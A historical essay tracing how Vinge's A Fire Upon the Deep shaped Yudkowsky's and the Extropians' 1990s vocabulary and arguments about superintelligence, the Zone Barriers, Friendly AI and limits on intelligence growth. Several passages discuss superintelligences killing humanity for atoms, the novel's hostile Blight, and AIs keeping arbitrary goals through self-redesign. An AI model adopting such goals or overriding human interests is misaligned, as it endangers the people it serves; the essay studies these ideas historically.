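In March 2024, members of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, mourned Vinge in the comments on *Vernor Vinge who coined the term technological singularity* (2024). One wrote that reading *A Fire Upon the Deep* had been "literally life-changing". Another credited the novel with the word "godshatter", which had become so familiar that one essay used it without defining it. These tributes are good evidence that people on the site love the book, but weaker evidence of what anyone took from it in the 1990s, because people misremember. The second commenter, for example, thought that Vinge had coined "Singularity" in his 1993 essay, though he had used it in *Omni* ten years earlier.

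The archives of the Extropians' mailing list are more useful, since every post has a date, while web pages from the period often changed. On 18 November 1996 Yudkowsky, then 17, announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" in a post headed *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He wanted to "forcibly drive home the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". The oldest copy that a commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find dates from 2000 and links to an institute founded that year. However, Yudkowsky quoted from the essay on the mailing list two weeks after announcing it, so some of the 1996 wording survives.

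### Powers and the Transcend

That later post, *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), is good early evidence of borrowing. Yudkowsky calls superintelligent beings "Powers" nine times and never explains the word, so he must have expected the list's other members to know it. At least one probably did, since the person he was answering went by Twirlip, the name of an alien in the novel who posts baffling messages on the Known Net.

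The Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg kept an online glossary of the movement's vocabulary. On his *Transhuman Page*, he defines a Power as a posthuman being of tremendous intelligence and capability, "possibly the result of transcending", and names *A Fire Upon the Deep* as the source. The page is undated, but one entry quotes a remark from August 1997, so this version can't be older than that.

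Sandberg also credits Vinge with the term "perversion attack", which means getting into someone's computer systems and using them against their owner. In the novel a perversion is a malign Power, and the Blight takes over ships, Skroderiders and whole civilizations in this way. But Sandberg's definition doesn't require a superintelligence, so an ordinary human hacker could carry out a perversion attack.

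"Transcend" is harder to trace, because other people had long used it and related words. SF Encyclopedia describes a general consensus in science fiction that transcended beings are incomprehensible, and one of its classic examples, Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953), is almost forty years older than Vinge's novel. In *Terminology* (Aegis, 1997), a member of the Extropians' list proposed a definition of "Transcendence" for Sandberg's glossary. She wanted to separate the transhumanist meaning from the religious one because of a cult then in the news, presumably Heaven's Gate. She defined transcendence as a change of identity, body or mind into a more complex state by physical means, without a soul moving to a higher plane. She didn't mention Vinge or his map of the galaxy.

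*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the manifesto that defined "singularitarian", contains a remark that clearly depends on the novel's map. Yudkowsky argues that greater-than-human intelligence requires better hardware, and that no new personal philosophy will produce it. He adds that a philosophy "imported from the Transcend" could perhaps quadruple people's IQs, "but not here". The joke makes sense only if the Transcend is a place from which people import things, as they do in the novel.

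The novel's words did not catch on everywhere. When More (2001) posted an updated list of Extropian neologisms, he included "Singularity", credited it to Vinge and dated it 1986, the year of *Marooned in Realtime*. He had no entry for Powers, the Transcend or the Zones. He did include other words from fiction, crediting "partial" to Greg Bear's *Eon* and citing Charles Platt's *The Silicon Man* for "infomorph". But he had last properly revised the list in 1994, and he wrote that it still lacked many terms it should have, including "singularitarian". The omission is therefore weak evidence of what people on the mailing list were reading.

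### Perceptual Transcend

Yudkowsky's most ambitious use of the novel's vocabulary was the "Perceptual Transcend", which he offered in December 1996 as a model of one possible Singularity. It rests on his definition of smartness, which starts with "semantic primitives", the ideas a mind takes in whole, and "semantic structures", the more complicated thoughts it has to build out of them. What a mind finds obvious depends on how it handles primitives, and what it can understand depends on how they fit together. To invent something, it must be able to handle the structures themselves.

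Understanding is easier than inventing. Most people who can follow the proof of a theorem could never have found it. Yudkowsky compares this gap to the one between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose answers it can check quickly.

A Perceptual Transcend happens when the structures of one generation of minds become the primitives of the next. The new minds find obvious anything the older minds could have invented, and obvious in retrospect anything the older minds could have understood with effort. After one such step from the present, a mind would take in all human knowledge at once, as people now take in a picture.

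Learning to read is a small example. A child builds each word out of letters, while a fluent adult sees the word at once and has attention left over for the sentence. The gain multiplies with each repetition. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind can hold seven primitives together. After one Perceptual Transcend, each of the seven is a structure that used to fill all seven places, so the mind holds 49 of the old primitives. After two, it holds 343. A human mind running a million times faster would still hold seven, and would have to assemble anything larger piece by piece.

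The idea is therefore an attempt to define a difference in kind. Vinge had only the dog analogy, but Yudkowsky's definition gives a test that someone could in principle apply to two minds without knowing how fast either one runs.

Yudkowsky thought such a step would be fairly easy to engineer. Given enough computing power, a designer could automate any structure until it worked as a primitive. He left open whether the resulting mind would think of new kinds of structure. If it didn't, the designer could still build the old kinds out of the new primitives, which would be enough to "hack up a Power". The Power should then be able to evolve better structures for itself. In the worst case, all progress would become automatic, with no conscious creativity, and people could "always go back to being mortal". Yudkowsky doubted there would be a second Perceptual Transcend, because he had thought of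 the idea in about thirty seconds and Powers could probably do better.

People already turn structures into primitives, which is a problem for the definition. Fluent readers have done it with thousands of words, and chess masters do it with positions. A critic could therefore say that Yudkowsky had taken something human brains do slowly and only in some areas, and extended it to everything at once, which would be a huge difference in degree. He answered that the new primitives would be too big for a human brain, which could only simulate them "through billions of years of labor". If he was right, no amount of practice would make them obvious to a person, and the difference would be one of kind. But he didn't estimate how big a primitive a human brain can hold.

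Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcend takes little more than the word "Transcend" from the novel, where it names a region of space. Yudkowsky uses it for an event in the history of minds. The nearest thing in the book is Pham's godshatter, which gives him finished plans whose reasons he can't see, though they would be obvious to a mind one Perceptual Transcend ahead of him.

### The list of Zone Barriers

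Yudkowsky borrowed more from the novel in his *List of Zone Barriers*, which he posted to the Extropians on 7 September 1998 during a discussion of Vinge. He used "Zone Barrier" to mean anything that would let humans and superintelligences exist in the same world. The list gives fourteen reasons why superintelligences might leave people alone, deal with them only a little, or keep the present world going. He hoped science fiction writers would find it useful, because the choice of barrier determines what sort of world a story can have.

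The list also appears in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a web page that began as his response to an online debate about the Singularity. The surviving copy has sixteen entries, so he presumably added two after the post. He describes the entries there as ways, "both plausible and science-fictional", to put human and superhuman minds in the same world or novel.

In 2003 Vinge wrote of the "bag of tricks" that his colleagues used to keep superhuman minds out of their plots. Yudkowsky had already listed these tricks and evaluated nearly all of them as forecasts.

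| Rating | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Moderate probability | Leakage; Life is meaningless |
| Low probability | The Mortal/Singularity Compact; The Archive |
| Slightly plausible | The simulation; The Embrace of Tides; Bottlenecks |
| Very slightly plausible | Lost souls; Conflicts between Powers; Weird motivations; on the web page only, Synchronization and The Pause |
| Not plausible | The best of all worlds; Zones of Thought; Basic upper limit; In silence and quiet |

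In the Leakage scenario, our universe is a bad place for superintelligences and easy to leave. Each one escapes almost as soon as it exists, perhaps leaving a few artifacts behind, and humanity carries on in an untouched world. Yudkowsky says the result would be like *Marooned in Realtime*. He rates something like Vinge's earlier way of keeping superintelligences out of a story as possible, but not the Zones.

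Yudkowsky added that Leakage incorporated the "noncompetitive ecology" of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics who later wrote *Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied the next day in *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (Bostrom, 1998). He presumed that Yudkowsky meant his singleton thesis, which held that a permanent singleton will form in the fairly near future. He had defined a singleton as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. Bostrom wrote that calling this noncompetitive could be misleading, because a singleton could choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside itself.

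This distinction affects what belongs on the list. Superintelligences that have left the universe don't compete with people because they want nothing that people have, which is a reason to expect humans to survive. A singleton has no competitors because nobody is strong enough to challenge it. That is no reason to expect humans to survive, since the singleton may still want everything they have. The sixteen-entry version of the list still has the original wording.

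Under the Mortal/Singularity Compact, every superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it. It gives this much because one species in a quintillion is in a position to check how earlier superintelligences behaved before going through its own Singularity. The recipients would live much like the characters in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who are software.

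In The Archive, people become superintelligent, but beyond some point they keep nothing of their old personality. If computing power is unlimited, their earlier versions can keep running as backups while their successors wander off. Yudkowsky thought this was probably the most enjoyable world for a human being, and he described it as Iain M. Banks's Culture meeting *A Fire Upon the Deep* in *Permutation City*.

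The Zones come seventh. Yudkowsky admired the "wonderful audacity" with which Vinge rules that higher thought can't occur except at the edge of the galaxy, but he did not see how this could happen outside science fiction. He still offered an explanation, in which all thought uses up a substance called "eganite", a name presumably taken from Egan. The Cloud People at the galactic core consume nearly all of it (Hal Finney had seen no reason to believe in them the year before). In this explanation, the Zones are one enormous mind, which is most intelligent in the Unthinking Depths, where nobody else can think at all, and thins out toward the High Transcend.

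This joke explains a surprising amount of the plot. Powers stop talking to the Beyond within about ten years because by then they have worked out how to "politely join the Cloud People". The Blight could kill Old One and reach so far down because it was stealing eganite. Countermeasure either persuaded the Cloud People to move their thoughts, which starved the Blight, or drained most of the eganite from that part of the galaxy. The theory is less good at explaining why antigravity also fails in the Slow Zone, since antigravity doesn't obviously depend on thought.

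The Embrace of Tides comes from David Brin's novel *Heaven's Reach* (1998). As Brin's species mature and grow more intelligent, they increasingly like to be near strong tidal forces, where gravity changes sharply over a short distance. Most eventually leave the busy parts of the galaxy for gigantic structures built around stars. Much later they move on to neutron stars and the edges of black holes, and finally dive in.

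Yudkowsky called this a weaker form of Zone Barrier, since it depends on what superintelligences want rather than on an absolute prohibition. He noted that Brin, like Vinge, does not even try to explain it. He still rated it above the Zones, because objects in the galaxy vary so widely that some regions might well be more attractive than others. But a preference protects people only while every superintelligence shares it, and a single one with different tastes could stay near Earth.

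In the same entry, Yudkowsky complained that novels with galactic Zones always seem to include a backwater full of primitive aliens. He had found the Tines "boring by contrast with the Transcendents". About half of *A Fire Upon the Deep* takes place among the Tines, who are Vinge's most original treatment of what a limited mind can do.

"Conflicts between Powers" begins with Pham's question in the novel about whether "the big boys" have wars. Each superintelligence wants Earth to develop along the path it prefers and acts to prevent any other. A Singularity normally depends on some unlikely event, such as the birth of an Einstein, and unlikely events are easy to disrupt. Together, the rivals would prevent all the geniuses and lucky breaks, along with the Hitlers and the nuclear wars. Technology would advance slowly through a "Slow Horizon" until a Singularity became inevitable. The superintelligences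 would in effect be enforcing something close to a Slow Zone. Yudkowsky had invented the scenario as a setting for fiction, and he recognized that it doesn't fit Earth's history, which includes both an Einstein and a Hitler.

In the two entries found only on the web page, people hold themselves back. Under Synchronization, all of humanity becomes more intelligent at the same pace, and nobody can create a self-improving AI for at least a thousand years of subjective time. Yudkowsky expected people to ruin this by cheating. Under The Pause, a group with far better nanotechnology than anyone else confiscates the world's advanced machines and declares a thousand-year holiday, during which nobody ages or transcends.

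By 1998 Yudkowsky was also using the novel's vocabulary differently. He now mostly wrote "SI" for superintelligence and "PSE" for post-Singularity entity, and he treated a Power as a rank above superintelligence, which it never was in Vinge's book. He imagined a fight in a disintegrating Archive between "humans and transhumans and SIs and Powers", apparently in ascending order. In the *Principles* he asked whether enhancement stops "at superintelligences or Powers or somewhere beyond".

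### *True Names* and the deep magic

Yudkowsky discovered the Singularity through *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, rather than through the novel. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), written on the same day as the list, he recalled borrowing the collection from a library. The second paragraph on page 47 said that human history will reach a place where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. He first thought, "Yes, he's right", then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He published "Staring" a few months later, so he probably read the passage in 1996.

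The *Principles* quote the same paragraph at greater length, as the place where Yudkowsky first heard the word "Singularity". A little further on, he writes that the novel "flashes future shock" while *True Names* "carries the deep magic". Future shock is Alvin Toffler's phrase for the distress caused by too much change in too short a time. Yudkowsky seems to mean that the novel is more dazzling but the collection contains the idea that matters. His reasons are probably in the surrounding paragraphs, where he asks whether a hunter-gatherer could have predicted Socrates, or Socrates the 1800s. The passage in *True Names* is about how little anyone can foresee, whereas a novel with Powers in it has to portray them.

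The Extropians didn't owe their start to the novel either. Max More read *True Names* in 1987 and *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989, but he didn't read *A Fire Upon the Deep* until February 1993. In his list of neologisms, he dates the word "Extropian" to 1988 and credits another term to an 11 November 1992 message on the group's email list. So the group had its name and its mailing list before he read the novel, though other members may have read it in the seven months between its publication and that message. Yudkowsky traces singularitarians back through transhumanism to libertarian science fiction and doesn't single out any one novel.

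*A Fire Upon the Deep* probably just gave people who already expected superintelligence better ways to talk about it. Showing that it did more would require a dated post from someone it converted. The LessWrong reader whose life the book changed doesn't say when that happened or what they believed before.

### The Blight as a warning

Early singularitarians took much less from the novel's plot. Those who borrowed the word "Power" from the novel had also read about the Blight, which murders the people who woke it. SF Encyclopedia calls the Blight "a dread AI Power". Yet Yudkowsky told the Extropians in December 1996 that "the Powers will be ethical".

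Yudkowsky argued that a Power would question its goals, as people do. Someone about to cross the room for a tissue will stop on noticing one within reach, because the walk no longer serves its purpose. Most chains of purposes end in a goal that evolution or upbringing supplied and nobody ever justified. A Power would question these final goals too, and would look for one that justifies itself, which Yudkowsky called the Meaning of Life. He thought there was good reason to expect such a goal to be the same for every observer. Until a Power found it, its goal would be to keep looking, and Yudkowsky had adopted the same goal for himself. How ethical the Power was would depend on whether this search could override its built-in goals. He therefore warned against giving machines anything like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which could backfire "in a major, major way".

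The argument has a gap, because a mind that questions all its goals may look for one that justifies itself, but such a goal may not exist. If it doesn't, the mind may keep the goals it started with.

Yudkowsky allowed that a Singularity might kill everyone. In 1996 he wrote that if human lives have an objective meaning, the Powers will know it, and that if human lives have none, he did not care whether people got "ground up for spare atoms". Two years later, in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he was still sure the Powers would be ethical but no longer sure this would save anyone, since efficiency might require taking people apart. He was prepared to accept that. "Is it so horrible," he asked, "if humanity dies giving birth to something greater?" He thought his commitment to the Singularity should be almost the same whether the chance of such outcomes was 0 or 90 per cent.

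*Singularity Analysis* reduces humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences need atoms for anything, whether they value humans, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade people by force. If they need atoms and don't value humans, everyone dies. If they value humans and wouldn't force them, people can remain as they are until they grow up. Yudkowsky saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said they changed every month.

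In all of these scenarios, superintelligences that kill people do so because they have correctly concluded that people don't matter. The Blight is dangerous in a different way, because it is far more intelligent than its makers but has no better values than a parasite. The researchers at the High Lab die creating something greater than themselves, and nobody in the novel, including the other Powers, thinks that creating it was worth their deaths.

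A superintelligence like the Blight would belong under "Weird motivations", the last of the Zone Barriers, in which superintelligences end up with "essentially arbitrary goals", perhaps ones that humans programmed into them. Yudkowsky rated this very slightly plausible and warned readers that it was "totally improbable and incredibly dangerous and must not be tried".

He argued that arbitrary goals would not survive self-improvement. A superintelligence would redesign itself many times as it developed. It could work out a well-justified goal again after each redesign, but if an arbitrary goal faded out even once, it would have no way to recover it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least for AIs humans could design, there is a definite point beyond which justified goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones. He thought it nearly certain that they would win out even if no such point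 existed. He considered it wishful thinking for people to expect their superintelligent future selves to go on enjoying chocolate.

A mind that redesigns itself would have every reason to check that its successor keeps its goal, just as a person who loves their children would refuse a pill that made them stop. Repeated redesign may still seem likely to erase an arbitrary goal, because even a 1 per cent chance of losing it for good each time would leave it less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting through 500 redesigns. That calculation treats the loss as an accident and ignores the mind's efforts to prevent it. In the novel, the Blight rebuilds itself in ten seconds and is no kinder afterwards. Vinge's story can't prove that real minds would behave like this, but it could have suggested this objection to the calculation.

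Yudkowsky discussed the Blight in his explanation of the Zones on the same list, where he wondered how it managed to kill Old One. He treated this as a physics puzzle and solved it with eganite, but did not ask why such an intelligent being would want to act as it does.

He had some excuse, because a thriller needs a villain, so a hostile Power in a novel is poor evidence about real ones. The experts in the book regard Old One's type as rarely malicious, and Vinge later called the Blight a bottom feeder. A reader could reasonably have decided that most Powers were harmless and that Vinge had picked an unusual one for the plot.

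The reversal came within about three years. In the *Principles*, first published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky recalls being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human, and he said that "the invention of Friendly AI" had complicated matters. Friendly AI was his name for a machine designed to be benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) sets out the design features and mental architecture required to produce one. He now considered it an open question whether an AI's actions would be "helpful or hostile", and he thought the answer depended partly on its designers' decisions.

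This was a big change for Yudkowsky, who had said that programming goals into a superintelligence must not be tried, but he still didn't want to write down a fixed set of rules. The *Principles* say that Friendly AI emphasizes matching or exceeding human ability in philosophy, not just specifying "some particular brand of altruism". In the same document, he still argued that superintelligence is safer to invent than a superweapon, writing that intelligence can at least have a conscience and that "we can rely on it not being blindly destructive".

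A later commenter wondered whether Yudkowsky would have invented Friendly AI several years earlier if *A Fire Upon the Deep*, rather than *True Names*, had introduced him to the Singularity. That is possible, since a single sentence on page 47 apparently settled his career, and someone who first read about superintelligence in the High Lab scenes might have begun by asking how to avoid waking a Blight. But he was writing about "Powers" by December 1996. If he took that word from the novel, as seems very likely, he had known about the Blight for at least three years before he decided that people would have to design benevolence. His passage in the *Principles* about changing his mind doesn't mention the Blight.

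## The argument over an upper limit on intelligence

In Vinge's galaxy, a mind cannot improve past the limit of its Zone unless it moves. The Extropians had no reason to think that a rule like this applied to Earth, so they argued about what else might limit intelligence. They often confused the question of how intelligent any mind can become with the question of how intelligent a mind can become before people stop understanding it, though the two can have different answers.

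### The 1996 thread

In November 1996 a discussion of David Zindell's novel *The Wild* on the Extropians' list turned into a thread titled "Zones of Thought". One member complained that Yudkowsky would accept only Powers and ruled out anything at an intermediate level, such as a brain the size of Jupiter. "One hundred percent absolutely correct!" Yudkowsky answered on 13 November. He could not imagine minds reaching an intermediate level and stopping there. He wrote that "everything goes to infinity" because a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings.

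His conclusion doesn't follow, because gains can go on forever and still add up to a finite amount. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of intelligence and each later one is r times as large as the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − r) and never passes it. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| r | Total after 10 improvements | Total after 100 improvements | Limit |
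|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | About 138,000 | None |

When r is 0.9, every mind in the series is smarter than its maker and can build something its maker could not have built. Yudkowsky's premise is true of all of them, but none gets past ten units. The improvements shrink until they are too small to matter, even though no mind decides to stop.

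The two kinds of series would also be hard to tell apart early on. After ten improvements, a series with r at 0.99 has reached 9.6 and one with r at 1.01 has reached 10.5, though the first will never pass 100 and the second will grow without limit. The table also counts improvements rather than years, so even an unlimited series would look like ordinary progress if each improvement took a decade.

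### Intelligence, efficiency and power

By 1998 Yudkowsky had a more careful model, which he set out in *Singularity Analysis*. He posted its main parts to the list on 7 September, the same day as the Zone Barriers, in *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The model describes a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite its own code, in terms of its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is its computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. As the AI becomes more intelligent, it can optimize its code better, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again.

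Power matters less at first because it stays roughly fixed while the program works on itself. It grows over months as ordinary engineers build faster computers, and grows sharply only once the AI is clever enough to advance technology itself, for example by designing better circuits or working out how proteins fold.

A bottleneck is a level at which extra intelligence adds almost no efficiency, meaning that r in the table has fallen close to zero. An AI stuck there might still get through by running searches that are ten times as wide and take ten times as long. But Yudkowsky thought this might not be enough if the problem lay deep in the program's overall design.

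At the Transcend Point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce another gain at least as large, or at least large enough to keep the process going, which corresponds to an r of 1 or more. The process then carries the AI to a "Singularity Point", where it also starts adding to its power. Yudkowsky wrote that what happens next depends "on who you ask". The growth might continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at a level unimaginably far above the human one. So by 1998 he had come to see "everything goes to infinity" as one possibility among several, and he could accept an upper limit as long as it was high enough.

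He expected the main bottleneck to be architecture. A program has to understand its own design to write itself new abilities. Otherwise, it can only tune the parts it has. His example was EURISKO, an early AI program that improved its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new fields. He thought architecture would also be the last bottleneck, though he admitted this was just a guess.

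The number of steps in the loop also matters. People who enhance their own intelligence have to improve a technology first and then wait for it to improve them. On 12 September Yudkowsky wrote that this slow, two-stage cycle is great for stories, but that an AI that improves itself in a single step "requires a great big Zone".

Robin Hanson, the economist who had organized the 1998 debate, doubted that the gains would keep up. He argued, in effect, that r falls as a mind improves, because designers make the easy improvements first. Students likewise learn the most valuable ideas early. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable, but chips did not improve any faster, because the design work had become harder too.

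On 17 September Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky replied that he might be alone there but not elsewhere, and named the roboticist Hans Moravec and Eric Drexler as allies. Naming allies could not settle the question, and neither man had a measurement of anything like r. The 1996 post had taken the shape of the curve for granted. Fifteen years after the exchange with Hanson, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed writing the returns down as explicit curves as the next step, so that each side could state formally which assumptions it thought the historical record had ruled out.

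### Could AI stall at the human level?

Max More was sure that AI would reach the human level, but he doubted that it would quickly go much further. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to build anything smarter than themselves. He also argued that a machine that thinks faster than one person has less of an advantage than it seems, because a community of people can divide up a problem. He thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, but he did not claim that there was a permanent limit.

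Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and then strengthened it. He observed that all people have roughly the same intelligence, and that this level might mark a bottleneck that stops every kind of mind. If AI had to stop somewhere, "the same place as all the other sentients" would be a reasonable guess. He added that the objection was supported by his own "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple way to make people much more intelligent must have an evolutionary disadvantage.

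Yudkowsky's main answer was that human intelligence has never redesigned the thing that produces it. Genes lay down the architecture of the brain, and a much simpler process of growth and learning wires it up. If evolution has stalled at improving brains by its own methods, that is little evidence of where a mind that rewrites itself would stall. Human brains may also have stopped growing because of the energy brain tissue uses, rather than because of a limit on thought. He believed that a few more neurons in the right place would make a person noticeably smarter, but conceded that this would be difficult to prove.

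This deals with the coincidence fairly well, but More's point about cognitive scientists needs a separate answer. Yudkowsky replied that a "human-equivalent" AI would in practice be well above human, because it would combine a person's judgement with a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten him in 1997. The merged player could wonder how to get a queen to a certain square, then blank out for a fraction of a second while it searched a million moves. An AI might also have a built-in sense for computer code, as people have for shapes, which would make it a much better programmer than its makers.

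The answer is persuasive about programming, but less so about whether good programming was what the cognitive scientists lacked. According to More, they needed fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Fast, accurate coding helps with those only to the extent that people can find them by trial and error.

Yudkowsky also argued that a badly written AI is more likely to shoot past people than a well-written one, because it would have more spare hardware. If the first seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain to do what a brain does, then once it learned to be as efficient as a brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1 per cent of its hardware, and it could use the other 99 per cent to grow. If very good programmers had instead built it, it might reach the human level on a tenth of a brain's power. It would then have no spare hardware, and could stay at the human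 level for years, until it had several times as much. He put the upper limit on this wait at ten years.

He predicted a bottleneck somewhere below the human level, then a sudden rise that would quickly pass that level. But he twice wrote that More could be right.

Two of Yudkowsky's Zone Barriers turn More's objection into settings for fiction. In "Bottlenecks", which he rated slightly plausible, the process stalls a little above the human level. The resulting beings have enormous, very fast minds but "basically human smartness and personality", which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Yudkowsky found the idea dull to the point of blasphemy, and complained that such characters are never any smarter than Kimball Kinnison, the hero of E. E. Smith's Lensman novels. His example was John Barnes's *Mother of Storms* (1994).

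The "basic upper limit" hypothesis replaces the stall with a law that no mind can be much better than a human one. Yudkowsky rated this not plausible and called the result "humans with pointy brains". The only argument he could see for it was that nobody had ever met a superhuman mind. He objected that he had sketched dozens of uses for a great deal of computing power, and that the limit would not even explain Fermi's paradox.

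Neither point against an upper limit is very strong. A list of uses for computing power doesn't show that the power would produce a better kind of mind. A limit on intelligence could exist even if it doesn't explain the silence of the galaxy, which human-level civilizations could still fill with radio signals. In the same document, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no arguments for an absolute limit. Hal Finney offered him one four days after Yudkowsky posted the extracts.

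### Finney's argument from search

When Finney wrote on 11 September 1998 about machines that each design a better machine, he began by asking "better at what?" IQ tests would do for the early generations, he wrote, but at some point the machines would be too clever for those tests and would have to write new ones. He did not see how a mind could reliably test for abilities it didn't have.

Yudkowsky answered the next day that a seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and that each module has a simple measure of success, such as speed or the ability to beat Deep Blue. A better mind overall would be one that was better at redesigning modules. These measures would give the AI something to aim at, but a mind made of excellent modules could still be poor at choosing what to do with them. Comparing "increments of intelligence" as equal or greater also requires a common unit, which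 neither man had.

Finney argued for a ceiling in his last paragraph. He suggested that intelligence may just be searching through possible solutions, and that cleverer people search more efficiently. If so, machines might surpass human genius but soon run into problems where the search "explodes" exponentially. Beyond that point, he wrote, "a tenfold increase in computer power brings only a modest improvement".

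A lock with n switches, each of which can be up or down, has 2<sup>n</sup> settings. If the only way to find the right one is by trying them, every extra switch doubles the work. Ten times the computing power lets a machine handle only about 3.3 more switches, because 2<sup>3.3</sup> is about 10. A million times the power adds about 20. A machine that can barely open a lock with 100 switches would need about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much power to open one with 200. If hardware doubled in speed every two years, the machine could handle one more switch every two years.

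This would slow Yudkowsky's loop badly. On problems like the lock, the loop could keep a steady pace only if each gain in intelligence equal to one more switch let the machine double its computing power or its efficiency. Finney called the result a ceiling on intelligence per amount of computing power. It is not strictly an upper limit on intelligence, since unlimited power would open a lock of any size. Vinge's half-serious law that software improves with the logarithm of the hardware's power describes the same kind of relationship.

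The exchange contains parts of two good replies. One is that a machine able to handle only modestly larger problems may still achieve much more. The number of possible chess games also grows exponentially with the number of moves, and Yudkowsky had already cited chess computers as proof that brute calculation can improve the quality of play. If looking one move further takes ten times the work, a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only three moves, but a player who sees three moves further will usually win.

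The other reply is that intelligent people mostly avoid searching. Someone who notices that the switches on the lock always come in matching pairs has only half as many choices to make. On a lock with 100 switches, this cuts the number of combinations by a factor of 2<sup>50</sup>, which helps as much as having about a million billion times more computing power. Finney allowed for this when he said that cleverer people search more efficiently. The argument then depends on whether hard problems always contain a hidden pattern for a better mind to find, or whether some are like a lock with no pattern.

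### What quantum computers change

Yudkowsky listed Finney's argument under "Basic upper limit" and suggested a different way around such a limit. Quantum computing, he wrote, "at least in theory, should allow handling of exponential search problems". He thought the more important question was whether a superintelligence would find anything worth searching for.

He was wrong about locks with no pattern. A quantum method that Lov Grover had published in 1996 finds the right setting among N possibilities in roughly the square root of N steps, and no quantum method can do substantially better on such a search. That reduces 2<sup>n</sup> steps to about 2<sup>n/2</sup>, which still grows exponentially. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, the machine could open locks with twice as many switches. After that, each tenfold increase in power would add 6.6 switches instead of 3.3.

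Quantum computers do much better on some problems with a suitable structure, most famously factoring large numbers. So Yudkowsky's reply holds for some exponential searches, but Finney's argument requires only that it fail for others.

Some problems are also hard no matter how intelligent the solver is. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another participant in the 1998 debate, gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, which has been proven impossible for any ordinary computer to solve efficiently. That limit applies to a Power as much as to a person. Nielsen admitted that limits of this kind were arguably not very interesting. A mind could be vastly superhuman and never need to solve a large case of the problem.

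### The Exponential Time Hypothesis, 1999–2026

Finney had assumed that interesting search problems become explosively harder as they grow. A year later the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi turned a similar assumption into a precise conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether n variables, each either true or false, can be set so that they meet every condition on a list. Each condition lists values for up to three of the variables and is met when at least one of them has its listed value.

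3-SAT is a good test of Finney's argument because, unlike the lock, it has a visible structure to exploit, and because a computer can translate any problem in NP into it. (NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check quickly.) Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on the hardest cases with n variables, for some constant c above zero. A smarter mind might find a faster algorithm, but the number of steps would still grow exponentially.

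People had already lowered the growth rate a good deal. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the record in August 2026 was about 1.307<sup>n</sup> steps. The table compares what extra computing achieves at each growth rate. The cubic row shows a problem without an explosion.

| Steps needed for size n | Ten times the computing | A million times the computing |
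|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>n</sup> (trying everything) | Adds 3.3 to n | Adds 20 |
| 2<sup>n/2</sup> (quantum search with no pattern) | Adds 6.6 | Adds 40 |
| 1.307<sup>n</sup> (best ordinary 3-SAT algorithm in August 2026) | Adds 8.6 | Adds 52 |
| n<sup>3</sup> | Multiplies n by 2.2 | Multiplies n by 100 |

On 3-SAT, better algorithms on an ordinary computer had therefore gained more than a quantum computer would gain by searching blindly. But in all three exponential rows, extra computing power only adds to n, while in the cubic row it multiplies n. If the hypothesis was true, no algorithm could change this for 3-SAT.

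In October 2026 AI systems proved the hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n, so no fixed c is small enough. The method also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and a computer has checked a formal version of the proof. A model at OpenAI independently reached a similar result.

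The new running time is 2 raised to a constant times n log log n / √(log n). The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, but very slowly. With the constant set to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n is 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, which is within a factor of about a thousand of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

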